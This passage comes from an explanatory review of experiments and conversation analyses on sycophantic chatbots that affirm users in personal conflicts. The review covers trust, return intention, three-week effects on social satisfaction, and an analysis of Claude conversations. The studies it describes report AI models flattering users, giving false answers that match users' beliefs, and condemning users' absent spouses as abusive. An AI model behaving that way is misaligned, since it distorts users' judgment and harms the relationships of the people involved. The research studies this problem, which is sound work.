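| Performance trust | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | 6–8% |
| Moral trust | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) | 6–9% |
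| Return intention | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) | 13% |

The percentages for trust and return intention cover only Studies 2a and 3. In Study 3, where people discussed their own conflicts, the groups differed by about 0.3 standard deviations on both trust and return intention, judging from the confidence intervals. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had talked to the affirming chatbot would give the higher rating about 58% of the time.

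The published percentages imply that users of the disapproving chatbot in Study 3 averaged about 4.7 on return intention and 5 or a little more on both kinds of trust, all above the midpoint of 4. Most people can apparently trust a chatbot or consider using it again without hearing that they were right.

### Two kinds of trust

Cheng and colleagues measured trust with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that distinguishes performance trust, the belief that an adviser is capable, from moral trust, the belief that it has integrity. A person can have one without the other. Nora, who canceled dinner with her partner's parents, might consider a friend honest but bad at judging what Ilan is feeling. She might think a chatbot is clever but designed to please her.

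Both kinds of trust were higher by similar amounts, although moral trust should have been lower if participants had seen the affirmation as flattery. Cheng and colleagues add that participants often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models merely echoed their views, but they don't give a count. Stanford University reports that participants rated the affirming and disapproving AI as equally objective, so they probably overlooked the bias rather than finding the affirming AI especially impartial.

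Cheng and colleagues take two explanations from earlier research. People like to see themselves as good and honorable, so they value advice that lets them do so. They also judge algorithms to be fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favors them. But people could prefer an affirming adviser without being flattered. Someone who is already sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will think better of a quiz partner who names it too. Similarly, someone who is convinced that they behaved well has a reason to think an adviser who agrees with them is more competent.

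The ratings can't separate these explanations. Like the results on perceived rightness, they are also limited because they compare affirmation only with disapproval. Some people in Study 3 may have rated the disapproving chatbot lower because its criticism was unfair.

People may also become suspicious when an adviser is both affirming and very friendly. In Study 2a, the close-friend tone canceled nearly all the gain in moral trust, though the estimate is imprecise.

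People also preferred advice they thought came from a human. In Study 2b, participants who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher, and their intention to return 0.67 points higher, than those who believed an AI had written it. The affirming AI therefore appealed to people because of what it told them, not because it was an AI.

### Feeling understood

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each describe a personal situation and discuss it with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order. Each conversation lasted three turns, and participants knew the chatbots only as Models A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to.

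Participants chose the affirming chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies shares of 25.0% and 20.4% for the other two chatbots, but it doesn't show which share belongs to which. Neither the order of the conversations nor the topic made a significant difference.

One of the alternatives was neutral, so a dislike of criticism can't fully explain this result. It is the best evidence that affirmation itself appeals to people.

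When explaining their choice, participants who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave useful advice as a reason. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. So some people who could compare several chatbots noticed a difference in objectivity, although participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called affirming models objective.

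Two of Ibrahim and colleagues' other studies fit this explanation. In one, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be if they discussed a personal situation with someone close to them or with an AI. They wanted emotional support, meaning understanding and care, much more from people than from AI (d = 0.77), but wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both. In the other, the study of 391 people, the affirming chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54), esteem support and certainty, but not significantly higher on advice and perspectives (d = 0.07). Its lead was largest for esteem and emotional support, the kinds of support that people most prefer to get from those close to them rather than from AI.

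The choice experiment may exaggerate the preference for affirmation. Removing all validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies may have made it sound colder than the products people normally use. Participants were also asked which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to, and their answers may partly reflect which one was pleasant to talk to. If they had been asked which they would consult before a difficult decision, more might have picked one of the other chatbots. Participants also gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been explaining a preference without knowing its real cause.

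### When extra flattery gains nothing

Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference in their experiment on economic decisions. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5, and chose whether a later conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. For a randomly selected 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, which gave everyone a small incentive to answer truthfully.

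The more sycophantic chatbot did slightly worse on all three measures. People rated it 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 points lower on enjoyment than the ordinary chatbot. The share who wanted to use the same chatbot again, about 65% overall, was 1.5 percentage points lower, though this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). These results come from about 10,000 conversations, enough to rule out a sizable preference for the extra flattery. The confidence interval for reuse allows an increase of at most about 0.1 percentage points.

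The choice of model mattered more. Participants rated conversations with GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than conversations with the older GPT-4o and were over five percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy and independent judgment before agreement while remaining respectful. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. The researchers randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss three policy proposals with it, including a four-day workweek.

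On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one on respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

The versions behaved very differently in a separate test, where a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong or alternative answer. By the end, the objective version was correct on 82% of the questions, the ordinary one on 60% and the strongly sycophantic one on 9%. Participants never saw this test, so they didn't knowingly prefer an unreliable adviser, but their ratings didn't indicate which version was unreliable.

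With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate differences between the ordinary and sycophantic models. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed warmth and tone along with agreement. People may have minded how the objective version disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

### Does liking rise and then fall?

People may like an adviser more as it becomes more affirming, but only up to a point, which would reconcile these results. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of affirmation users like best. The table orders the comparisons by how affirming the chatbots were.

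| Study | Less affirming | More affirming | Effect of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Study 3 | Disapproving | Affirming | Trust, quality and return ratings higher by 0.4 to 0.6 points out of 7 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, Study 5 | Neutral, challenging | Affirming | 55% chose the affirming chatbot |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Ordinary | Satisfaction 0.64 and trust 0.52 points higher out of 5 |
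| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | More sycophantic | Usefulness 0.07 and enjoyment 0.03 points lower out of 5 |

There is fairly good evidence that liking rises with affirmation and then levels off. This pattern also resolves the apparent conflict between Cheng and colleagues' findings and those of Conlon and Schwardmann. The affirming chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' Study 3 endorsed users' actions about as often as ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 did, so that experiment compared an ordinary level of affirmation with a much lower one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary level with a much higher one. People could easily prefer the ordinary level in both cases.

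The evidence for an actual fall is weak because it rests on very small differences in one experiment, which the subject matter could explain. Participants estimating a tax bill or dividing a budget need information, and a chatbot provides less of it when it fills its replies with reassurance. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were keener to talk to the AI about tasks with a correct answer, and less keen when the decision involved a moral trade-off. Someone upset about a quarrel may want reassurance for its own sake and tolerate much more of it.

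Another possibility is that liking falls when people notice the flattery, regardless of how much there is. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

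When the chatbot praised people, they rated it less authentic if it adopted their opinion (3.55) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). When its tone was neutral, the pattern reversed, with 4.09 for adopting their opinion and 3.71 for staying balanced. Judging by the published standard errors, neither gap is clearly different from zero on its own, so the evidence for this pattern comes from the difference between the two gaps (p = 0.033).

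Participants' comments help explain the result. Some people who got both praise and agreement called the chatbot disingenuous, and one compared it to a "yes man". A participant who got agreement in a neutral tone thought the chatbot had sided with him because he was making good points, not because of its programming, although it had instructions to agree with whatever he argued.

This resembles Study 2a, where affirmation raised moral trust in the machine-like replies but hardly at all in the friendly ones. An adviser that calmly tells Nora she did nothing wrong may win more trust than one that also congratulates her on her honesty. However, Sun and Wang found that praise affected trust and intended use only indirectly, through perceived authenticity. Praise also made the chatbot feel more like a social companion, and people who felt this trusted it more, so the overall effect of praise on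 trust could be positive or negative.

Flattery can also lower trust when the facts contradict it. In an experiment with 100 people, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) tested a model that gave false answers to match what users seemed to believe. Participants showed trust in it only 58% of the time, and their trust fell over the course of the task, while trust rose in the comparison group. But Nora can't look up who was right in a quarrel, so if a chatbot wrongly tells her that she owes nobody an apology, nothing in the conversation will expose the mistake.

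To test whether liking falls, researchers would have to vary affirmation across several levels in conversations about one kind of problem. They could randomly assign people who are in a quarrel to a neutral chatbot, an ordinary one or one of several increasingly sycophantic ones, and then give them a real choice of whether to use it again. Naveed and Fain's design comes closest, but it used policy debates and small groups.

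### What "dependence" means

According to the title of the *Science* article, sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", but Cheng and colleagues measured intention to return, which participants stated after a single reply or conversation.

In the ordinary sense, people depend on an adviser if they keep consulting it, act on its advice without checking, or find it hard to decide without it. In clinical use, dependence is stronger and usually means that someone struggles to cut down even when the habit is harming them. Cheng and colleagues observed none of this, because participants had no chance to come back, follow the advice in a later conflict or try to manage without it. Expecting to return to an adviser isn't enough to show dependence, since someone who is pleased with a plumber will also expect to call the same one next time.

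Return intention also doesn't show whether people would use chatbots more overall. A participant might choose an affirming chatbot over a disapproving one but still ask AI for advice only as often as before.

Conlon and Schwardmann came closer to measuring behavior, because participants' choice to use the same chatbot again could take effect. But the choice was about a later conversation in the same session, which typically took an hour. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants attended scheduled sessions and received a bonus for completing all of them, so we can't tell from their attendance how often they would have returned on their own.

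Research on stronger forms of dependence is also inconclusive. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that these bonds can matter a great deal to people, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. "Greater willingness to return" would describe Cheng and colleagues' results more accurately than "dependence".

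### Does user approval make chatbots more affirming?

If developers train their models on ratings like these, the higher ratings could have effects well beyond the experiments. Cheng and colleagues argue that this creates a "perverse" incentive, because "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". The incentive arises only if users prefer affirming replies, training on that preference makes models more affirming, and those models keep people coming back. Developers then have little reason to make the models less affirming.

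**Users prefer affirming replies.** This step has the best evidence. People rated affirming advisers above disapproving ones, and a majority chose an affirming chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one. But people don't seem to prefer replies much more affirming than those of today's ordinary models, at least for economic decisions and policy debates.

**Training passes this preference on to chatbots.** Developers often train chatbots by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that model scores highly. If people tend to pick the reply that tells Nora she did nothing wrong, the chatbot will learn to write more replies like it. Naveed and Fain cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people sometimes preferred replies that agreed with the user, even though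 those replies weren't more truthful.

The experiments on quarrels only partly support this step. A paid rater who compares two replies to Nora has no personal reason to want her to be innocent, and might prefer the more balanced reply. Users' ratings of their own conversations are closer to what Cheng and colleagues measured, so the effect on training depends on whose ratings developers use. Cheng and colleagues think training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing, but they didn't train any models to test this.

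More direct evidence comes from a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 and described as "overly flattering or agreeable". Sun and Wang report that the company blamed its focus on short-term user satisfaction. This is one developer's explanation of one episode, but it is what we would expect if the argument is right. The withdrawal also shows that developers sometimes have reasons to reduce flattery.

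The evidence that affirming models keep people coming back is thin. Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people said they intended to return, and Conlon and Schwardmann found slightly less demand for the more sycophantic chatbot. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people averaged 3.3 exchanges with the strongly sycophantic version and 3.6 with the objective one, which was not a significant difference. Participants were paid and could have at most seven exchanges per topic, so the result is little evidence of what people do in their free time. Still, Naveed and Fain found no sign that flattery prolongs conversations.

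**Developers have little reason to change.** Researchers draw different conclusions on this point. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and call for regulation, including tests of models before release. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that market forces aren't pushing towards greater sycophancy. They cite the results about demand and the lack of a significant trend towards more sycophancy in models since 2024.

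Both could be right. If companies have settled on the amount of affirmation that users like best, competition gives them no reason to increase or reduce it. That amount would be fairly harmless for economic decisions, where ordinary chatbots seem to draw people away from their first inclination. It would be more worrying for quarrels if it makes people less willing to apologize than they would have been without advice.

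## What changes over weeks of affirming advice?

Most of the experiments described so far measured people's reactions within about an hour. But someone who likes an affirming chatbot may talk to it several times a week, and see the friends and partners they discuss with it in between. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks. Those who had an affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who had a neutral one, and came slightly closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. It is unclear whether people with the affirming chatbot were worse off than they would have been without any chatbot.

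### After a single conversation

Before the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues ran three short studies. Studies 1 and 2 found that people want emotional and esteem support more from those close to them than from AI, and that an affirming chatbot scored higher than a neutral one on emotional support, esteem support and certainty. The researchers conclude that affirming AI provides what people associate with close relationships. Study 2 does show that affirmation makes a chatbot more comforting, but because nobody rated a friend, it can't show whether the chatbot is as comforting as one.

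In Study 3, people who had just discussed a problem with an affirming chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough than people who had used a neutral one (d = 0.26). They also expected to need slightly more effort to get the person they would normally ask for advice to understand (d = 0.18).

Both effects were a little larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner (d = 0.29 and 0.21). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that AI may compete differently with different relationships, but these figures barely differ from those for the whole sample, and how close people felt to their confidant made no significant difference.

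Participants in Study 3 did not have the conversation as part of the experiment. Nora, who canceled dinner with her partner's parents, might for example expect to spend an hour explaining herself to a friend, then find that the friend understands at once. Feeling that she has talked enough isn't necessarily bad, since it could spare the friend from hearing about the same evening a fourth time. But it would matter if this friend was the only person who would have told her to call Ilan's parents.

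### Three weeks with the same chatbot

For Study 4, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,400 American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without one. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, each 7 to 20 turns long. The chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and stored no memory between conversations.

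Participants chose each topic from a list of 16. Some topics involved other people, while others, such as neglecting sleep, mainly concerned the user. The researchers had written all of them around something unwise that a user had done or was considering, so the study concentrates on situations in which affirmation could do harm. Many everyday requests for advice involve nothing unwise, so affirming and neutral replies to them would probably differ less in their effects.

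GPT-4o tends to affirm people even when not told to, so the neutral chatbot needed its second step, which removed validating language from each draft. In an invented example, "It makes complete sense that you stayed home, though Ilan may have felt let down" might become "You stayed home, and Ilan may have felt let down."

This makes the neutral chatbot more reserved than ordinary chatbots, so the study doesn't show the effect of switching from an ordinary chatbot to a more affirming one. The second step may also have removed some sympathy along with the endorsement, and that loss could explain part of any difference between the groups.

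### What differed and what didn't

The table compares the affirming group with the neutral group. A positive d means that the affirming group scored higher.

| Outcome | d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from the chatbot relative to close others | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
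| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's own life | 0.11 | 0.080 |

Satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.19 points. With about 340 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.05 to 0.33. Both groups were fairly content, and a difference of this size would be hard to notice in any one person. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effect is real and lasts, but the number of users doesn't make the estimate more certain.

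The difference in social satisfaction may not be real. Before collecting data, the researchers named four primary outcomes: preference for AI over people as a source of advice, feeling understood by people, intellectual humility, and self-enhancement (the tendency to rate oneself above others). Only the first differed clearly between the affirming and neutral groups. They had registered social satisfaction as one of several exploratory measures. Even after their correction for multiple comparisons, an exploratory result needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

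According to the article's full title, human interaction comes to feel more effortful and less satisfying "over time". The finding about effort comes from Study 3, in which people talked to a chatbot once and then predicted how effortful a conversation with a person would be. The finding about satisfaction is a difference between two groups during the three weeks, which doesn't show that satisfaction declined within either group.

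The preference result has a similar limit. On a seven-point scale, the gap between how inclined people were to ask their chatbot and how inclined they were to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the affirming group than in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues report that this difference appeared early and persisted, so it seems to have lasted through the later weeks without growing. The study also lacks a true baseline for measuring growth, because the first survey covered AI chatbots in general and the weekly ones covered the participant's own chatbot.

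Participants in both groups did come to feel slightly more understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster in the affirming group. The statistical model may make such trends look more certain than they are, because it assumed that everyone changed at the same rate. The researchers had originally planned to let the rate vary from person to person.

The results that showed no difference also vary in how much they rule out. The interval for intellectual humility runs from about −0.10 to 0.12, so a sizable loss of humility is unlikely. The interval for feeling understood by other people runs from about −0.23 to 0.07, so a fall as large as the one in satisfaction is possible. Time spent with others is a crude measure, because Nora could see Ilan every evening for three weeks without mentioning the dinner. The researchers didn't survey the participants' friends and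 partners, who might have noticed changes that the participants missed.

No group seemed especially vulnerable. The strength of participants' social networks, their agreeableness and their earlier trust in AI advice made no significant difference to the primary outcomes. The affirming chatbot's effect on emotional well-being didn't differ from that of the other two.

### The group without a chatbot

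The control group could have shown whether affirmation lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. If people without a chatbot had averaged 5.7, affirmation would account for the whole difference. If they had averaged 5.5, the affirming chatbot would have had no effect and the neutral one would have raised satisfaction. This could happen if reading other people's perspectives again and again made users easier to get on with, or if the neutral chatbot's reserve made friends seem warm by comparison.

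Ibrahim and colleagues' main text gives no outcome results for the control group. The group completed only the first and last surveys, while the ratings of satisfaction and social time came from surveys during the three weeks. So the control group apparently has no matching ratings for the most important finding here. It is more useful for checking outcomes such as humility, which the researchers measured at the start and the end.

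The surveys also included questions about what participants had done with the advice. The article reports that the affirming group had stronger intentions to act on it, but not whether they acted on it more often.

Dropout could also have affected the results. In the chatbot groups, 15.7% of people missed at least one of the 12 sessions, while 10% of the control group failed to complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36), but a χ² of 2.05 gives that p-value only if the test compared three groups. These were presumably the three chatbot groups, which is the relevant test for comparing affirming with neutral. Even if dropout rates were similar, different kinds of people may have left each group. Some may have left the affirming group because the flattery annoyed them, and others may have left the neutral group because it seemed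 cold. The researchers used every answer they had, including those from people who dropped out, but their method assumes that the earlier answers are a good enough guide to the missing ones.

### Why might satisfaction have been lower?

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that an affirming chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. They support this with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the step is the gap between how well people felt understood by others and by their chatbot. The gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the affirming group, and the researchers estimate that this narrowing accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

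The gap combines two ratings, though, and each may affect a different part of the analysis. The affirming chatbot seems to have narrowed the gap mostly by making people feel better understood by the chatbot, since their feeling of being understood by other people hardly changed. Within each group, however, the people with a wide gap will often be those whose friends understand them well, and such people are naturally more satisfied with their social lives. The analysis multiplies the chatbot's effect on the gap by the gap's association with satisfaction. It could therefore indicate that a narrower gap lowers satisfaction even if feelings about the chatbot had no effect on satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues found that feeling understood by the AI did not explain the effect on its own, which fits this reading at least as well as theirs.

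They also tried to explain why people became more inclined to ask the chatbot. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of that effect, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they must overlap, probably because a person who enjoys a conversation tends to rate it highly on all three. Certainty didn't explain the preference, which suggests that people weren't drawn to the affirming chatbot mainly because it made them surer of their views. But the experiment randomized only which chatbot people used, not how understood or certain they felt, so even this conclusion is tentative.

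A simpler possibility is that people rated their friends shortly after a pleasant conversation with the AI, and the comparison briefly lowered their ratings. Researchers could check this by asking about social satisfaction on days without a session.

### What repeated use does without extra affirmation

Other trials suggest that some changes come from talking to a chatbot repeatedly, whether or not it is especially affirming. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) had 992 people discuss topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They varied how much information the chatbot had about the user, but not how affirming it was. One version had no personal information, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a long questionnaire.

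In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.15 points a day. They also found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. People didn't feel any closer to the chatbot when it knew more about them. At the end, participants found it more acceptable than before to share intimate information with AI (by 0.74 points) or to seek friendship from it (by 0.47).

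Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary. After seeing the results, they suggested that a chatbot drawing on stored data feels more like a machine and so is harder to treat as a substitute for a person. The difference between the questionnaire group and the group without personalization was significant for experts but only marginally significant for friends. The study had no group without AI, so answering the same questions twice or spending a week thinking about relationship problems might also have changed people's answers.

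A longer trial distinguished how appealing people found a chatbot from how attached they became to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with *relationship-seeking*, which includes joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional or political topics.

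The trial shows how reactions to an appealing chatbot change over time, though it tested relationship-seeking rather than affirmation, and a chummy chatbot could still tell Nora that she was wrong. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher both on sadness when conversations ended and on the wish to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group that had only a single conversation showed no such effect on future companionship a month later.

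Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction. They classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Wanting and liking could each rise or fall, so purely random changes would put about a quarter of people in this group. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, about one more person showed the pattern.

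After a month, the warmer versions had produced some attachment but had no detectable effect on people's mental health or social lives. The difference in a combined score of loneliness and social connection was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10, so any harm or benefit was probably very small. Loneliness isn't the same as satisfaction with social interactions, so this result doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, but it makes a large general effect on social life less likely.

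Ibrahim and colleagues found a small rise over three weeks in how well understood people felt, while Kirk and colleagues found a fall of 1.7 points out of 100 per week, which was steeper for the relationship-seeking versions of the AI. People may feel understood for longer by an AI that affirms them than by one that simulates friendship. But the trials also used different models, topics and questions, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial had more conversations, any of which could help explain the difference.

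### How many people follow the advice

Advice can affect a relationship only if someone acts on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and answered questions about it two to three weeks later. Most discussed a personal problem involving health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

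About 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. For the control group, following advice could mean something as minor as trying a new recipe. But 62% of those with the most serious problems also said they had followed the advice, and people were not clearly more or less likely to follow it when more was at stake.

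These are self-reports, and participants may have wanted to seem cooperative. Following advice also doesn't mean the advice changed anything. If Nora already plans to wait for Ilan to speak first and a chatbot calls this sensible, she will follow the advice by doing what she would have done anyway. Affirming advice is the easiest to follow in this sense. But this may not be the full explanation, since Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them.

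The researchers didn't vary how affirming the chatbot was, but they used a model to score the conversations for sycophancy. The overall score was unrelated to whether people followed the advice. When the researchers broke the score into parts, participants who received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice. This link may be due to chance, because they looked at several parts after seeing the overall result. It may also reflect the participants, since someone eager to change their life could both draw more praise from the chatbot and be more likely to act.

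Following the advice didn't seem to improve well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up the groups no longer differed. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who feel better are more inclined to try things. Everyone in the study had talked to an AI, so the results can't show how they would have felt otherwise.

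### The case for friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, responded to the research on affirming AI in a 2026 *Science* commentary, *In defense of social friction*. Its abstract reads "Sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviors." In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry says that the more people work with a chatbot, the more they notice its flattering comments, and that "it makes us feel good". Ibrahim and colleagues cite her commentary when they suggest that repeated affirmation may change what people find satisfying or seek out in conversations with others.

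Friction here means the awkward parts of dealing with people, such as disagreement, misunderstanding and the effort of explaining oneself. Nora finds Ilan's two days of silence unpleasant, but she learns from it that the dinner mattered to him more than she had thought. A chatbot that relieves her discomfort may also remove her reason for asking him about the silence. If this happens often enough, she may get less practice at such conversations and find them harder to tolerate.

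The three-week trial gives this argument limited support. It found lower satisfaction with social interactions and a growing readiness to take problems to a chatbot instead, both of which the argument would predict. But it didn't find that people spent less time together, lost humility or felt less understood by others, which we might also expect if affirmation were already weakening their ability to deal with one another. The separate experiment with 1,099 people found no loss of perspective-taking after one conversation. Social skills may take much longer than three weeks to weaken, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test them directly. They mention the possibility only as a question for later research.

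A neutral chatbot also never gets tired of the subject, takes offense or needs Nora to listen to its own problems. If the damage comes from missing the experience of dealing with someone who has needs of their own, users of the neutral chatbot would suffer it too, and comparing them with users of the affirming one would hide it. The control group is the right comparison for detecting that damage. The challenging chatbot offers disagreement without a person behind it, so if its users became humbler than those of the affirming chatbot, disagreement alone might be enough to explain the difference. The article reports results on humility only for the comparison with the neutral chatbot.

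## What do conversation records and personal accounts show people doing?

Outside the experiments, some people act on what a chatbot tells them about their relationships. They send messages it wrote, confront relatives, quote its verdicts in quarrels and leave their partners. The evidence comes from two analyses of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and from interviews, press reports and surveys. Unlike most of the experiments, this evidence includes things people did, but it has no comparison groups, so we can seldom tell whether someone would have done the same without the chatbot.

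### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. AI models, rather than the researchers, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these and described what the user and the AI had done in the relevant ones. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group for the researchers.

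The researchers were looking for *disempowerment*, by which they meant an AI system leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have such an effect. They called the effect *actualized* only if the user wrote something indicating that it had happened, such as "I sent it and I regret it".

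The table applies the three categories to Nora, who canceled dinner with her partner Ilan's parents. The numbers of actualized cases are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type | What it might look like for Nora | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms that Ilan is manipulating her | 7,200 (0.48%) | 1 in 1,300 | About 720 (0.048%) |
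| Value judgment distortion | She lets the chatbot decide what she owes his parents | 7,883 (0.53%) | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The chatbot writes her messages to Ilan and she sends them | 13,172 (0.88%) | 1 in 6,000 | About 270 (0.018%) |

Severe cases were rare, but the risk varied by topic. Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate, with about 8% of conversations having moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with less than 1% for software development. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows a relationship figure closer to 9.5%.

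None of these figures measures how often the AI affirmed users. To reach the moderate level for value judgments, a user has to ask the AI regularly to settle what is right, so Nora's single question about the dinner would probably count as mild at most. Her conversations could also reach the moderate level if the chatbot kept telling her she was wrong and she left the judgment to it. Reality distortion is more closely linked to affirmation, because its most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. Its most common subject was what somebody else thought or felt.

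The ratings are also approximate. To check them, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy when there are only four. A model that rated everything "mild" would have done so whenever the person hadn't chosen "severe".

### Verdicts on people who weren't there

Sharma and colleagues describe several groups of people who asked the AI to judge a partner or relative. In one group about marriages, users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong or whether their spouse was a narcissist. The AI called the spouse's behavior "gaslighting" or "abuse" and told users their perceptions and needs were legitimate. Users reported confronting their spouses, sending AI-drafted messages, and planning separations.

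In another group, the AI told people having affairs that their spouses were "emotionally dead" and that the affair meant "choosing authenticity". In a third, it told users in family conflicts that they had done the right thing and "don't owe them anything", and many made decisions about confronting relatives or cutting off contact. In the records, these replies are the closest to the affirming replies in the experiments, and telling users they "don't owe them anything" bears directly on whether to make amends.

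In a fourth group, some users expressed mixed feelings about their spouse or corrected the AI's picture of the marriage, and the AI typically treated this as a sign that they were playing down abuse. This is perhaps the most worrying pattern, because such second thoughts might otherwise have led a user to talk to their spouse.

Some of the AI's verdicts may have been right, though. Other users in the sample disclosed domestic violence, and someone whose partner is hurting them may need to hear that they are not to blame. Neither the researchers nor the model that rated the conversations could find out what the spouses had done.

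The quoted phrases come from model-written summaries, which were meant to illustrate the conversations without repeating them verbatim. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that such summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts. The tables describing these groups don't give their sizes, so we can't tell whether a pattern came from dozens of marriages or thousands.

### Messages people sent and regretted

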